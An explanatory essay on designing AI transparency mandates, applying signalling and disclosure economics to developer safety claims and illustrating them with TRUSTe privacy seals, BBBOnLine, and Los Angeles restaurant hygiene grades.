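# Designing AI transparency mandates that separate trustworthy developers from untrustworthy ones

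## How a disclosure rule can separate good developers from bad ones

A transparency mandate is a legal rule that makes companies publish information about their products, label the products, or ask for people's consent before using them. These rules appeal to legislators working on AI because they restrict developers less than most alternatives do. A developer can keep building what it wants as long as it tells the public about it. California requires the developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess severe risks. New York City requires employers who screen job applicants with software to publish the results of a bias audit.

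The public can use this information to choose between developers only if it differs between good and bad ones. Suppose two companies announce that they test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but one of them only runs a few quick checks. In this section, a trustworthy developer is one whose practices meet the standard it claims, and an untrustworthy developer is one that makes the same claim without meeting it. If both can publish the same document just as easily, readers can't use the documents to tell them apart. Economists have worked on this problem since 1970, mostly using used cars, job applicants and boxes of fruit as examples, and their models show fairly exactly when a disclosure helps.

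### When buyers cannot see quality

The modern theory begins with Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, called it "probably the single most important contribution" to the economics of information. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows from driving it whether it is a lemon, but a buyer does not. Buyers therefore pay one price for all used cars, based on their average quality. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

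Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can stop all trade. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at only three-quarters of p, so buyers refuse at any price.

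Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract worse sellers or customers when quality is hidden. Akerlof gave the real example of health insurance for Americans over 65. As the premium rises, the people still willing to pay it are more and more certain that they will need treatment, so the insurer has to raise it again.

Akerlof observed that the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers that buyers lump together. If an AI developer spends a year on safety testing but cannot prove it, the industry's reputation improves and the developer itself gains little. He also observed that the losses from dishonesty include the honest business it prevents, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

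Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem: guarantees, brand names, chains, and licences for doctors and barbers. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets an unhappy customer retaliate by not coming back. A licence or diploma is only as credible as its certifier, the third party that checks a claim and vouches for it. Akerlof's example was a talented student who gains little from the grades of an unreliable school.

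### Signals that cost the worse type more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what good sellers can do on their own to stand out. A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer something they cannot see directly. Spence used the word only for things people can change, such as education, not fixed attributes such as age. His central point is that a signal distinguishes people only if sending it is a greater burden for the worse ones. If the burden is the same for everyone, everyone facing the same reward makes the same choice.

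In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2, but an employer cannot tell them apart at hiring. Education does not change what anyone produces. Less able workers find it harder, so y units cost them y and cost able workers only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker skips the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, which means y* is above 1. An able worker gets it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's experience with new hires keeps confirming the belief behind the pay scale. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which good and bad actors choose different signals and observers can tell them apart.

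The same market can also settle into a much less useful pooling equilibrium, in which both types send the same signal and observers learn nothing. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer believes that anyone without a modest qualification, which costs the less able 0.4 and the able 0.2, must be less able. Workers with the qualification get the average wage of 1.5, and workers without it would get 1. Everybody acquires it, because anyone who didn't would be worse off. The employer never meets an applicant without it, and so never discovers that the belief is baseless. Spence concluded that a job market can sustain stable prerequisites that convey no information. A compliance document that every company files, and that no company dares to omit, could be just as uninformative.

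Spence also found that sorting can do more harm than good. In the half-and-half case, an able worker in the separating equilibrium keeps 2 − y*/2, which is always below the 1.5 that everyone would earn without signalling. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 wastes more effort without sorting workers any better. A regulator should therefore look for the least burdensome requirement that still keeps the bad type out.

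There may be no disclosure requirement that trustworthy developers would meet and untrustworthy ones would not. Education can't separate more able workers from less able ones if they can buy only one unit, which both groups would buy, or three, which neither would. Disclosure fails in the same way if an AI developer's only options are a one-page pledge that anyone could sign and an audit that costs more than customers would repay.

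### Why silence can count as bad news

Education is an indirect signal, but a seller with hard evidence can show it directly. In 1981 two economists argued that this changes the result completely. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers expect buyers to reason this way, so every seller with apples in the box discloses how many there are.

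In what economists call unravelling, the best sellers disclose their quality to avoid being taken for average, the next best then have the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a version of this for a salesman who can withhold any of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also meant the model to cover a regulated firm facing a regulator. Lecture notes from MIT describe the lemons principle and the full disclosure principle as roughly inverses of each other. The main difference is that sellers cannot prove quality under the first and can prove it at no cost under the second.

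Unravelling depends on several assumptions, most of which are hard to satisfy in AI safety. If it worked, developers with good safety results would publish them, the public would infer that the others had worse results, and no mandate would be needed.

The theorem requires that lying be impossible or certain to come out. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim that "we take safety seriously" is also too vague. Disclosure must be free as well, and Grossman stated that the theorem fails when it is not. Finally, readers must be suspicious enough to read silence as the worst news, though laboratory experiments have since found that real people are less suspicious than that.

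Milgrom pointed out a further assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose one developer never tested for dangerous capabilities, and another did but disliked the result. If both stay silent, an outsider who does not know which tests took place cannot conclude from the silence that either is hiding a bad result.

Even good developers may have reason not to disclose. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge workers directly. Some able workers then skip the signal, because better-informed employers hire them without it. Likewise, a good developer whose main customers can inspect its systems might see no point in a public certificate, so the lack of one does not prove bad practice.

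Grossman suggested that when quality is hard to verify but results are not, sellers can tie payment to results instead. A lawyer who cannot prove a record of skill can offer to charge $1,000 after a loss and $10,000 after a win. A weak lawyer would lose money on those terms. Warranties work the same way, letting buyers check events that both sides can observe later instead of the seller's statements.

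### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use "cheap talk" for the opposite extreme from Grossman's apples, statements that nobody can verify and that have no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. The sender reports only a rough category, never the exact truth. In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are, and a sender whose preferences nearly match the receiver's can convey quite a lot.

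A sender whose interests oppose the receiver's may be unable to convey anything. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare note that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages are uninformative, and that some games have no other kind. One example is a game in which the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. This describes developers fairly well when the subject is their own safety, because trustworthy and untrustworthy developers alike would like the public to believe their models are safe. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied this to the industry's ethics principles and public pledges, concluding that explicit statements of commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent. They become signals only if the companies that make them reliably behave differently from those that do not, which depends partly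 on how hard the statements are to fake.

Most real disclosures fall between cheap talk, where a sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can't lie at all. A developer can lie in a filing, but it runs some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of one scale and studies the middle, where a sender can misreport at a cost. One source of that cost, familiar from taxation, is random audits with penalties for those who are caught.

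In Kartik's model, almost everyone exaggerates. Readers know this and discount what they read, so a sender who told the plain truth would look worse than it is. Low-quality senders still reveal themselves, because larger lies would hurt them more than they helped, but senders near the top cluster at the highest claims. The outcome is partly separating, meaning that readers can tell some types apart but not others. The cluster shrinks as lying becomes more harmful to the sender, but it never quite disappears because there is a ceiling on what anyone can claim. Safety disclosures might well follow this pattern, with readers able to identify careless developers but not to distinguish among the rest, who would all claim to be "industry-leading".

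### What changes when disclosure is compulsory

In all these models the seller chooses whether to disclose, and the buyer can learn from that choice. When a mandate requires every developer to publish a safety document, nobody can learn anything about a developer from whether it published one, so only the document's content can separate good developers from bad ones.

The case for a mandate is strongest where unravelling fails, since elsewhere sellers would disclose anyway. Grossman made this argument in 1981, and distinguished a law that requires disclosure from a law against lying. But unravelling usually fails because outsiders cannot easily check what a seller says, and requiring a statement about safety testing does not by itself make it easier to verify. A mandate can still penalize false statements, prevent developers from staying silent, and set a fixed list of questions. The list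 matters when, as Grossman conceded, buyers have no idea what to ask.

Grossman also argued that mandates could make things worse, because a broad duty to disclose everything material invites lawsuits whenever something goes wrong. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and buyers can no longer judge quality from the disclosures. He advised treating his conclusion against mandates "with extreme caution" where disclosure is costly, as it is for a developer documenting how it tests a large model.

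A mandate with a fixed list also has a weakness, because untrustworthy developers can see exactly what to imitate. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for a firm that screens job applicants with an algorithm. The algorithm uses one feature that makes people more productive, such as education, and another that is only correlated with talent and takes almost no effort to change. When the firm publishes the algorithm, less talented applicants copy the second feature, and it stops being informative. Talented applicants must then put more effort into the first. If they can improve it much more easily than less talented applicants can, the firm can fully distinguish the two groups.

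If their advantage is small, everyone invests and the firm can't tell the groups apart. The firm can still benefit, because the people it hires are on average more productive than before. A safety mandate could likewise improve what developers do without helping anyone distinguish between them. One would have to look for that benefit in the developers' conduct, since their documents would all look alike.

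Legislators can also restore some choice, for instance by letting developers pick between an audit and legal liability, so that outsiders can learn from what each developer picks.

### The condition for separation

A small calculation brings these ideas together. It is easiest to begin with a voluntary claim, such as a statement that a developer tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. Four quantities matter:

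- V is what a developer gains if readers believe the claim, through extra sales, say, or cheaper insurance.
- c is the cost of making the disclosure.
- q is the chance that a checker catches a false claim.
- F is the penalty that follows.

Assume that a liar whom the checker catches keeps V, because the sales have already happened, and that a developer that stays silent gains and pays nothing. A trustworthy developer discloses if V is at least c. An untrustworthy one pays c as well and also faces an expected penalty of q times F, so it stays silent if V is no more than c + qF. The two types separate when both conditions hold:

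c ≤ V ≤ c + qF

The right-hand side is the expected cost of a false claim, which is the cost of imitating a trustworthy developer plus the chance of detection times the penalty. It corresponds to the extra schooling cost in Spence's model. The paperwork costs trustworthy and untrustworthy developers the same, so the difference in their costs comes entirely from the risk that a false claim is detected.

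Suppose a false claim brings in V = $10 million, costs c = $1 million to make, and carries a penalty of F = $50 million if caught. If the checker catches one false claim in ten, the expected cost of lying is 1 + 5 = $6 million, so untrustworthy developers make the same claim as trustworthy ones, and the two types pool. If the checker catches one in four, the expected cost is 1 + 12.5 = $13.5 million, and untrustworthy developers don't make the claim. The threshold is a detection rate of q = (V − c)/F, or 18%. Below it, even a penalty five times the gain doesn't deter lying.

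Readers who realise that liars are also making the claim will discount it, and this can partly separate honest developers from dishonest ones. Suppose readers value the claim in proportion to the share of honest developers among those making it, and that lying again costs 6 million. If 80% of developers are trustworthy, the claim is worth 8 million even when everyone makes it, so every liar joins and pooling is complete. If only half are trustworthy, the claim would be worth 5 million if everyone made it, which is less than the cost of lying. Liars then join only until 60% of claimants are honest and the claim is worth exactly 6 million. At that point, two-thirds of the untrustworthy developers make the claim and a third stay silent. Silence then reliably identifies a developer as untrustworthy, but making the claim is only weak evidence of honesty.

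The critical detection rate of 18% assumes that liars keep their gain, V, even when caught. If detection also wipes out V, because customers leave or a regulator takes back the profit, the rate falls to 15%. Under a mandate, an untrustworthy developer must file something and pays the reporting cost, c, whether it lies or confesses, so raising c for everyone doesn't deter lying. Separation then requires V ≤ qF, and if liars keep V, the critical rate rises from 18% to 20%.

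So far V has been the same for both types of developer. If it differs, the result can be a reverse signal, a mark of trust whose holders are on average less trustworthy than those without it. For example, a careful, well-known developer whose customers already know its work might gain only half a million from a safety seal that costs 1 million, so it does not apply. An unknown and careless developer would gain 10 million from the same seal and, at a detection rate of 10%, risks 6 million, so it does apply. Every seal on the market then belongs to a careless company. Buyers who learn from experience, as Spence's employers do, would come to distrust the seal, but the reverse signal can last a long time where buyers seldom find out how a product has affected them.

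### Wrongful flags and inattentive readers

Checkers also wrongly flag some honest firms, for example when an auditor misreads a test result or a regulator treats an innocent omission as fraud. An honest developer that has a probability e of being wrongly flagged and paying the same penalty F will make the claim only if c + eF ≤ V. With the numbers above, e can be at most 18%. If e is higher, honest developers avoid the claim or, if the law compels them to file, write documents so vague that nobody could call them false.

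It is no accident that 18% appears again. Separation under a voluntary scheme requires

e ≤ (V − c)/F ≤ q

so the same figure has to be a ceiling on wrongful flags and a floor on correct ones. A checker that flags honest and dishonest firms equally often cannot separate them, whatever the fine. Doubling the penalty to 100 million halves the figure to 9%. Liars then stay away even if the checker catches only one in ten, but honest developers leave once wrongful flags pass 9%, where before they would have tolerated twice as many. Heavy penalties can make up for infrequent checks. They cannot make up for inaccurate ones.

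The other complication is that V depends on how many people act on a disclosure. If only 5% of those who could act on it do so, and V shrinks in proportion, V falls from 10 million to 0.5 million. That is less than the 1 million it costs to disclose, so no developer would disclose voluntarily, however good its record.

A legislator might respond by mandating disclosure, and developers would then file the documents. The filings might be truthful, since lying would gain a developer half a million but carry an expected penalty of 5 million. Anyone who read them could then tell careful developers from careless ones. But 95% of readers would go on choosing as before, so careless developers would lose almost nothing by admitting their carelessness.

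Longer documents don't solve this problem. Milgrom analysed a version of the sales model in which the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts up to that limit and omits the rest. However, an insurer or government purchasing office that reads the documents carefully and acts on what it finds can restore most of V, even if ordinary users never read them.

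### Four questions for every case

The quantities in the calculation are rarely available for a real scheme. For example, nobody publishes the chance that a false privacy seal will be discovered. But each corresponds to something one can look up or reasonably estimate, and four questions cover most of what is needed.

- Who checks the claim? The answer bears on both q and e. It matters whether the checker sees the system itself or only the developer's description of it, and who pays the checker.
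- What does a false claim cost? This includes the fine in the statute, how often anyone has imposed it, and whether the developer keeps the business it won in the meantime.
- Who reads the disclosure, and can they act on it? A reader with no alternative supplier adds nothing to V.
- Who can stay out? If disclosure is voluntary, the absence of a claim may be informative, provided readers notice it and good developers have no other reason for silence. If it is compulsory, the content has to do all the work, and one should look for the exits that remain, such as a size threshold, a narrow definition, or a developer's own judgement that the rule does not apply to it.

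## Privacy seals on websites: the TRUSTe programme

A privacy seal is a logo on a website showing that an outside organisation has approved how the site handles personal information. The two best-known seals of the early web came from TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. BBBOnLine was an arm of the Better Business Bureau, a North American network of associations that handle complaints about local businesses. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

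Websites chose whether to apply for TRUSTe's seal. The economist Benjamin Edelman later found that sites with the seal were on average less trustworthy than sites without it, which makes it a real example of a reverse signal.

### How TRUSTe sold and checked its seal

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit. In *What's the Difference between You and Your Competition?* (2007), it told website owners that the seal would "build confidence with consumers and drive revenue". Applicants filled in a form assessing their own practices. According to TRUSTe's *Begin Building Trust Now* (2007), an account representative then reviewed the site with them and suggested revisions before TRUSTe issued the seal. Afterwards TRUSTe monitored the site and took complaints from users.

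Applicants paid TRUSTe an annual fee in advance. Under its licence agreement (TRUSTe, 2000), the fee rose with the company's revenue, and TRUSTe promised to refund it if it turned the company down. TRUSTe therefore kept the fee only if it approved the site. It also risked little by approving a bad site, because the agreement made the site cover TRUSTe's costs if anyone sued TRUSTe over the site's conduct.

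TRUSTe mostly reviewed a site's privacy policy, which few visitors read. A site had to disclose what data it collected and give users some choice about it, but TRUSTe did not restrict what software the site offered or how much email it sent. Connolly (2008), in *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy*, recounts that TRUSTe first planned three icons, for good, acceptable and bad privacy practices. No site wanted to display the bad one, so TRUSTe switched to a single seal. The seal could also cover less than visitors supposed. In 1999, privacy advocates complained that AOL had given members' details to telemarketers, but TRUSTe took no action because it had certified aol.com and not members.aol.com.

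Sites rarely lost the seal. In a fact sheet covering its 2005 financial year, TRUSTe (2007) reported 592 automated scans of member sites, of which 294 ended in failure or probation. The most common fault was a badly installed link for verifying the seal. Users sent 2,613 complaints that year, and TRUSTe expelled one company from a programme of roughly 2,600 sites. An untrustworthy site could expect to lose little more than the fee by making a false claim.

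### Edelman's comparison

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, took a list of about 529,000 popular websites from a large US internet provider and checked which of them TRUSTe and BBBOnLine had certified. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with automated systems. One system entered a new email address into every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. Another installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Others looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

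| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

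A more serious worry was that certified sites tend to be complicated, and a site with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a few static pages can. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with email forms or downloads. TRUSTe's sites still did worse, but by less, so complexity seems to account for part of the original gap. For a heavily visited site, ignoring differences between types of address, his coefficients imply a failure rate of about 7% with the seal and 5% without it.

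The 50 included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was installed on people's computers without their consent and resisted removal. They also included Maxmoolah, which offered "free" gifts. A single email address given to Maxmoolah received 485 emails a week.

The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have treated it as weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy. Seeing the seal multiplied the odds of that by about 2.2, which raised the probability for an average site from 2.5% to 5.4%. A visitor who already put the chance at 20% should have raised it to about 36%, if the same ratio held among suspicious-looking sites. But about 19 in 20 sealed sites passed the tests, and avoiding every sealed site would have meant avoiding Apple and Disney. The absence of a seal was almost uninformative, because fewer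 than one site in 500 had one.

### Why untrustworthy sites wanted the seal

Certified sites can be worse than the rest only if some good sites choose not to apply, as Edelman (2006) pointed out in a longer draft of the same paper. A weak check alone does not make them worse. If TRUSTe had refused only the worst sites and all the others had joined, its members would still have been slightly better than average.

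His model of that choice assumes that some visitors are naive and trust any seal, while the others ignore it. A site gains from applying if

n × π × p × r > c

where n is the number of visitors a year, π the profit on a sale, p the share of visitors who are naive, r the increase in a naive visitor's chance of buying, and c the annual cost of the seal. Suppose two sites each have 100,000 visitors, a profit of $5 per sale and 40% naive visitors. One is obscure, and the seal raises a naive visitor's chance of buying by two percentage points, which is worth $4,000 a year. The other is well known, and the seal adds only a tenth of a point, worth $200. If the seal costs $1,000, only the obscure site applies.

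A site that mistreats its customers is less likely to already have a good reputation, though obscure sites are not necessarily bad. It may also make more money from each visitor it persuades to trust it. TRUSTe's rules barely restricted spyware or junk mail, so sites that used them could buy the seal at the usual price.

Well-known companies did join, including Microsoft and eBay. Edelman argues that the large companies behind TRUSTe wanted private certification to avoid regulation by the FTC. Their presence gave the seal a good reputation, which less reputable sites could exploit. His historical figures fit this account. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. However, he had no ratings from the earlier years, so he applied recent ratings to old membership lists and assumed that sites had not changed.

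Visitors had little chance of learning from experience to distrust the seal. Someone who gets junk mail weeks after filling in a form can't easily trace it to a particular site, let alone to the seal on that site. New users also kept arriving. Connolly describes a 2003 experiment by Moores in which 42% of consumers recognised TRUSTe's seal as genuine, and 15% said the same of a fake made from clip art.

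### TRUSTe's reply

When Edelman first posted the study in September 2006, TRUSTe (2006) rejected it on its blog. It said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also disputed some of his examples, saying that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had left the programme and that FunWebProducts, which distributed browser toolbars, had appeared on the membership list only because of a database error.

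Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight. He also found six near-identical sites listed alongside FunWebProducts. If all seven were errors and all were among his 50 bad sites, removing them would lower the share of bad sites among those TRUSTe certified from 5.4% to 4.7%. About 28 of the 50 would have to be errors for that share to fall to the comparison group's 2.5%.

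The 12% failure rate is weaker evidence of effective screening by TRUSTe than it appears. Suppose, generously, that every rejected applicant was untrustworthy. Out of 100 applicants, TRUSTe would have rejected 12 untrustworthy ones and admitted 88, of which about five were also untrustworthy. The total of 17 in 100 is nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal. TRUSTe would have caught about 70% of the untrustworthy applicants, but it needed to catch nearly 90% for its members to match sites without the seal. If it rejected applicants for other reasons, such as incomplete paperwork, the 12% is little evidence of its ability to spot untrustworthy sites.

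The claim that every site had to make changes doesn't help readers tell good applicants from bad ones, since it applied to all of them. Some of the changes may have improved privacy, but Edelman noted that TRUSTe did not report what they were, even in general terms.

TRUSTe's best argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. SiteAdvisor measured junk mail, spyware and similar nuisances, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. SiteAdvisor could also miss real privacy violations, such as a company secretly selling its customers' phone numbers. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, defended the measure by arguing that users took the seal as a general mark of good conduct, regardless of what TRUSTe's rules required.

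That defence is reasonable for judging what visitors should have inferred, but less so for judging whether TRUSTe enforced its own standard. The evidence on privacy itself is thinner and mixed. Edelman cites a study by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. He also cites a study by Jamal and colleagues, who examined 34 well-known certified sites and found that they tended to keep the commitments that came with their seals.

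The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 3.4% in Edelman's historical series covers all 1,554 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 2006, while the 5.4% covers only the 924 popular ones. These percentages work out to about 53 and 50 bad sites, so the less popular members appear to include almost none. They may have been better, or SiteAdvisor may have tested fewer of them.

### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

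In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over two charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe stated on its website that it recertified every company holding its seal each year, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had let sites go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

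TRUSTe (2014) replied that the missed reviews involved clients on multi-year contracts and were less than 10% of those due in the period. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive added that over 90% of these clients had two-year contracts, so most still had a review every other year.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. Connolly put its lowest annual fee in 2008 at $500. The settlement also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certified companies. Each future violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000. The case concerned whether TRUSTe had carried out the reviews it advertised, not whether the sites deserved their seals. Edelman had proposed making certifiers liable for their most egregious mistakes in awarding seals.

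### What stricter entry cost BBBOnLine

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified. At the time of Edelman's study, it charged up to $7,000 a year, compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, so the fee alone can't explain the different results. The main difference was in how they admitted sites. An applicant for BBBOnLine's privacy seal had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. The local bureaus were also close enough to applicants to know something about them. But customers could still put pressure on BBBOnLine. Connolly cites a case from 2000 in which it withdrew a published decision, apparently because eBay had threatened to leave.

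The evidence that its seal was a good sign is also weaker than the 1.0% suggests. If the seal had meant nothing, we would expect about seven bad sites among the 287, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman found no statistically significant benefit in any of his regressions. His table gives a negative coefficient for complex sites, but he writes that the good result held for them, so the minus sign may be a misprint. The difference between the 1.0% and TRUSTe's 5.4% is much less likely to be due to chance.

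BBBOnLine's careful admission process was slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. By the time of Edelman's study, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates. Its reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny, had more than 27,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal holders. BBBOnLine stopped taking new applicants for the privacy seal in 2007 and closed the programme on 1 July 2008. By October 2007, TRUSTe (2007) was already advertising its own seal as an alternative for companies affected by the closure.

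## Restaurant hygiene grades and app privacy labels

Websites could choose whether to buy TRUSTe's seal, but a government or an app store can require every seller to show the same short label, so that buyers can compare sellers at a glance. Los Angeles County has done this since 1998 with hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and Apple has done it since December 2020 with privacy labels in its App Store. Both are much easier to read than an inspection report or a privacy policy. The main difference is that a county inspector grades a restaurant after visiting its kitchen, while an app's developer writes the app's privacy label.

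### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. The county already inspected restaurants, so the main change was that customers could see the results. Inspectors start from 100 and deduct fixed amounts, such as five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its score.

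Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the change using inspection results, hospital records and the sales tax payments of individual restaurants. They estimated that compulsory display raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A instead of a B was worth roughly $13,000 in annual revenue.

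Display was not compulsory everywhere at first, because each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. Until a city did, its restaurants received cards but did not have to display them. Customers apparently did not assume the worst about a restaurant with no card, as they would have if unravelling had worked. Revenue rose by 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and the results for lower grades were not significantly different. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led customers to think display was compulsory everywhere, so they took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet. Scores still rose by 3.25 points under voluntary display, but restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

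Maricopa County in Arizona made its restaurant hygiene grades voluntary in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to an online grade. The best A restaurants were less likely to post their grades than weaker A restaurants, possibly because they felt no need to prove themselves. A missing grade was therefore not a reliable sign of poor hygiene. This resembles Kurlat and Scheuer's model, in which some able workers skip the signal.

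Higher scores in Los Angeles could also have come from more lenient inspectors. Before the cards, scores were spread smoothly, but afterwards they spiked sharply at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

There were two main reasons to believe that kitchens had also become cleaner. Deductions for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation, fell by 19%. Inspectors would find these faults harder to ignore, because the next inspector would see that they had been there for some time. Hospital admissions for food poisoning also fell, by an estimated 20%.

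### The dispute over food poisoning

Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. The three researchers had initially accepted the figure. While designing a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and King County, they found that food-poisoning admissions fluctuate too much for a trial to detect even a 20% fall reliably, so they returned to the Los Angeles case to see why the effect had been so clear there.

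Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to 1983–2009 and added the illnesses that California requires doctors and laboratories to report. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California just before the cards arrived. The main source appeared to be one large egg ranch. Cases then fell for several years, probably in part because egg producers introduced testing and vaccination.

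Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year the cards appeared, the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had missed. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern California counties and found an equally large "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

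The statistical model had a separate flaw. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. The usual calculation takes the change in food poisoning in Los Angeles minus the change elsewhere, then subtracts the same difference for the other illnesses. Outside Los Angeles, food poisoning was falling while other digestive illnesses were rising, but their model assumed that both followed the same trend there.

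Ho and colleagues showed how much this matters by using the rest of Southern California as the comparison. They measured hospital admissions in logarithms, so a change of −0.19 is a fall of about 17%. Admissions for food poisoning fell by 0.19 in both places, while those for other digestive illnesses rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere, so grading had almost no apparent effect. The original model replaced both of the comparison region's trends with their average, a fall of 0.05. This made food poisoning in Los Angeles appear to fall by 0.15 more than elsewhere, and other illnesses appear to rise by 0.14 more. Together these differences produced a spurious effect of −0.28, a fall of about a quarter.

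When Ho and colleagues corrected the model and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, the estimated effect of compulsory cards shrank from −0.31 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. It lost significance when they either compared Los Angeles with Southern California instead or counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

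In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The decline had begun in 1994 and covered a region of over 55,000 square miles. If grading had caused the decline, it should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and built up gradually, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants.

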